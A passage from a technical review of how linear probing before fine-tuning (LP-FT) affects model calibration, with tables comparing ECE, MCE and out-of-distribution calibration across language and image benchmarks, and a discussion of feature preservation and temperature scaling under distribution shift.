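| RTE | 28.6 | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.1% | 64.0% | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| WiC | 32.5 | 25.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 39.2% | 18.7% | 22.2% |
| CB | 33.5 | 15.6% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| CoLA | 34.6 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 47.2% | 54.6% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
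| SST-2 | 109 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 4.8% | 6.2% |

The increase in ECE from FT to LP-FT does not grow with the head norm. It is largest on BoolQ, where the norm is only 12.7, and about one point on SST-2, where the norm is 109. LP-FT has the higher MCE on seven of the eight datasets, but MCE depends on a single bin, which may contain very few examples. RTE has only 277 test examples for 15 bins, and its two MCE values have standard deviations of about 8 points. The difference is more reliable on BoolQ, which has 3,270 test examples and standard deviations below 2 points.

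The LoRA results give the idea more support. Probing before LoRA raised ECE on all eight datasets, including RTE, where plain LoRA's ECE was far below its error rate. On MRPC, SST-2 and WSC, plain LoRA seems to have learned little beyond giving one answer, but ECE also rose on the other five datasets. Probing therefore probably makes these models more overconfident. Because probing changes more than the head's norm, the comparison can't show that the norm is responsible.

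Temperature scaling corrects uniform overconfidence from any source, so its success doesn't show that the norm is the cause either. On RTE, scaling lowered ECE by 16.0 points for FT and 16.2 for LP-FT. After scaling, FT had the lower ECE on four datasets and LP-FT on four others.

Small differences in calibration may also reflect the length of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked language models over ten epochs of fine-tuning and found that a score of how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The FT and LP-FT models that Tomihari and Sato compared may have trained for different numbers of epochs.

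### Higher OOD accuracy with worse OOD calibration

All of these language tests use ID data. Trivedi and colleagues measured calibration on ID and OOD images. Their score is 1 minus the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so higher is better. The root mean square weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. Two of their tables give conflicting values for LP on DomainNet, so this comparison covers only the other two datasets.

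| Dataset | Method | ID calibration | OOD calibration | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | LP | 0.931 | 0.912 | 81.2% |
| Living-17 | FT | 0.887 | 0.930 | 71.7% |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 0.978 | 0.874 | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 0.959 | 0.870 | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | FT | 0.967 | 0.923 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 0.952 | 0.886 | 86.8% |

On Living-17, LP-FT had the best calibration on ID data. On OOD data, it was almost 11 points more accurate than FT but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-10, FT was better calibrated than LP-FT on both ID and OOD data. LP-FT's advantage in OOD accuracy therefore does not require good OOD calibration.

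FT's good OOD calibration on Living-17 may come from underconfidence. Its ID accuracy was 95%, so its average confidence could be at most 5 points too high, yet its ID calibration error was 11.3 points. Confidence that is too low on ID data can fit OOD data better, because the model is right less often there. The underconfidence is only an inference, because calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

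The type of shift matters too. When the group added noise, blur and similar corruptions to the Living-17 test images, LP-FT was better calibrated than FT (0.947 against 0.902). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, FT was better calibrated (0.836 against 0.785).

The modified probes from the same study come closer to testing whether a better-calibrated start helps. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary probe had an OOD calibration score of 0.870. All the modified probes scored higher, and fine-tuning from them gave OOD accuracy about two points higher. But stronger uncertainty-driven perturbations raised the probe's calibration score from 0.902 to 0.953 while accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 88.6% to 88.4%. If calibration caused the gain, accuracy should have risen too.

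Fine-tuning can also erase differences in the probe's calibration. On Living-17, averaging several sparse heads lowered the probe's ID score from 0.931 to 0.881. After fine-tuning, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.978 starting from the ordinary probe and 0.976 starting from the averaged one.

### Calibration as a result of preserved features

Preserving the pretrained features could improve calibration directly. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) first tested RoBERTa-base on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words. Its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven collections of text. They then fine-tuned it to recognise questions with the same meaning. During fine-tuning, its average confidence on Wikipedia passages, which are unrelated to that task, rose to nearly 100%.

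They compared FT with methods that keep the network closer to its pretrained state. Adapters add small trainable modules to a frozen network. Weight decay towards the pretrained values penalises movement away from them, and Mixout randomly resets weights to those values during training. Their own method continues the hidden-word task alongside fine-tuning. The table gives OOD results for inference between sentences (MNLI), paraphrases (TwitterPPDB) and everyday situations (HellaSWAG).

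| Method | MNLI, ECE | MNLI, accuracy | TwitterPPDB, ECE | TwitterPPDB, accuracy | HellaSWAG, ECE | HellaSWAG, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 4.1% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 86.2% | 8.8% | 43.0% |
| LoRA | 1.7% | 77.5% | 8.6% | 85.5% | 4.4% | 43.2% |
| Adapters | 2.0% | 79.2% | 9.8% | 85.6% | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 0.9% | 78.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% | 8.2% | 42.7% |
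| Mixout | 1.1% | 78.8% | 5.8% | 83.7% | 7.5% | 45.2% |
| Hidden-word task added | 1.2% | 79.4% | 1.3% | 86.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |

Most of these methods improved OOD calibration, with adapters on HellaSWAG as an exception, but they often didn't improve accuracy. On MNLI, every alternative cut ECE by more than half but was slightly less accurate than FT. Adding the hidden-word task reduced ECE on TwitterPPDB from 10.1% to 1.3% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

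He and colleagues did not test LP-FT, so their conclusion may not apply to it. LP-FT also preserves features, but it usually adds a large head, which could offset the benefit. On Living-17, LP-FT's features had a CKA score of 0.99 with the pretrained ones, yet its OOD calibration was worse than FT's.

Fine-tuning may also leave a model poorly calibrated without destroying the relevant information. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the original base model to correct the confidence of language models after further training. A linear projection was enough to reduce average ECE to 0.138, and a three-layer network lowered it only slightly further, to 0.123.

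### Correcting confidence under distribution shift

A temperature chosen on ID data fits the model's confidence to its accuracy on that data. In the example of 100 predictions, scaling lowered the confidence of the larger group to 79%, close to its accuracy of 80%. If a shift reduced that accuracy to 60% and left the logits unchanged, the group would be 19 points overconfident at the same temperature.

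Recent tests confirm that temperature scaling is unreliable under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that this and other corrections applied after training worked well on ID images and mild corruptions, but made ECE worse than no correction on ImageNet-A, a severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar failure in satellite-image models with frozen feature extractors. Under simulated cloud cover, temperature scaling raised the average error from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on Earth observation data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. The reduction from about 22% to 5% on RTE therefore does not show how well temperature scaling would correct LP-FT on OOD data.

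Changing the training can help more. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that combining label smoothing with a penalty on overconfident predictions gave fine-tuned models the best calibration under shift on six of eight datasets before any later correction, though it often made ID calibration somewhat worse. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) anchors a model's confidence to its uncertainty early in training. This gave lower ECE than most other methods at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

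In fine-tuned CLIP models, confidence can also drift while accuracy barely changes. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) measured the distance between the fine-tuned and original models' logits at each epoch. On classes absent from the fine-tuning data, accuracy changed only gradually, while ECE and this distance rose together after an early optimum.

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared CaRot, a method designed to improve both accuracy and calibration, with existing methods including FT and LP-FT. Averaged over five shifts from ImageNet, CaRot's accuracy was 1.51 points higher than that of the best existing methods, and its ECE was 0.0123 lower. Because CaRot targets both, the joint gain doesn't show that better calibration made the model more accurate.
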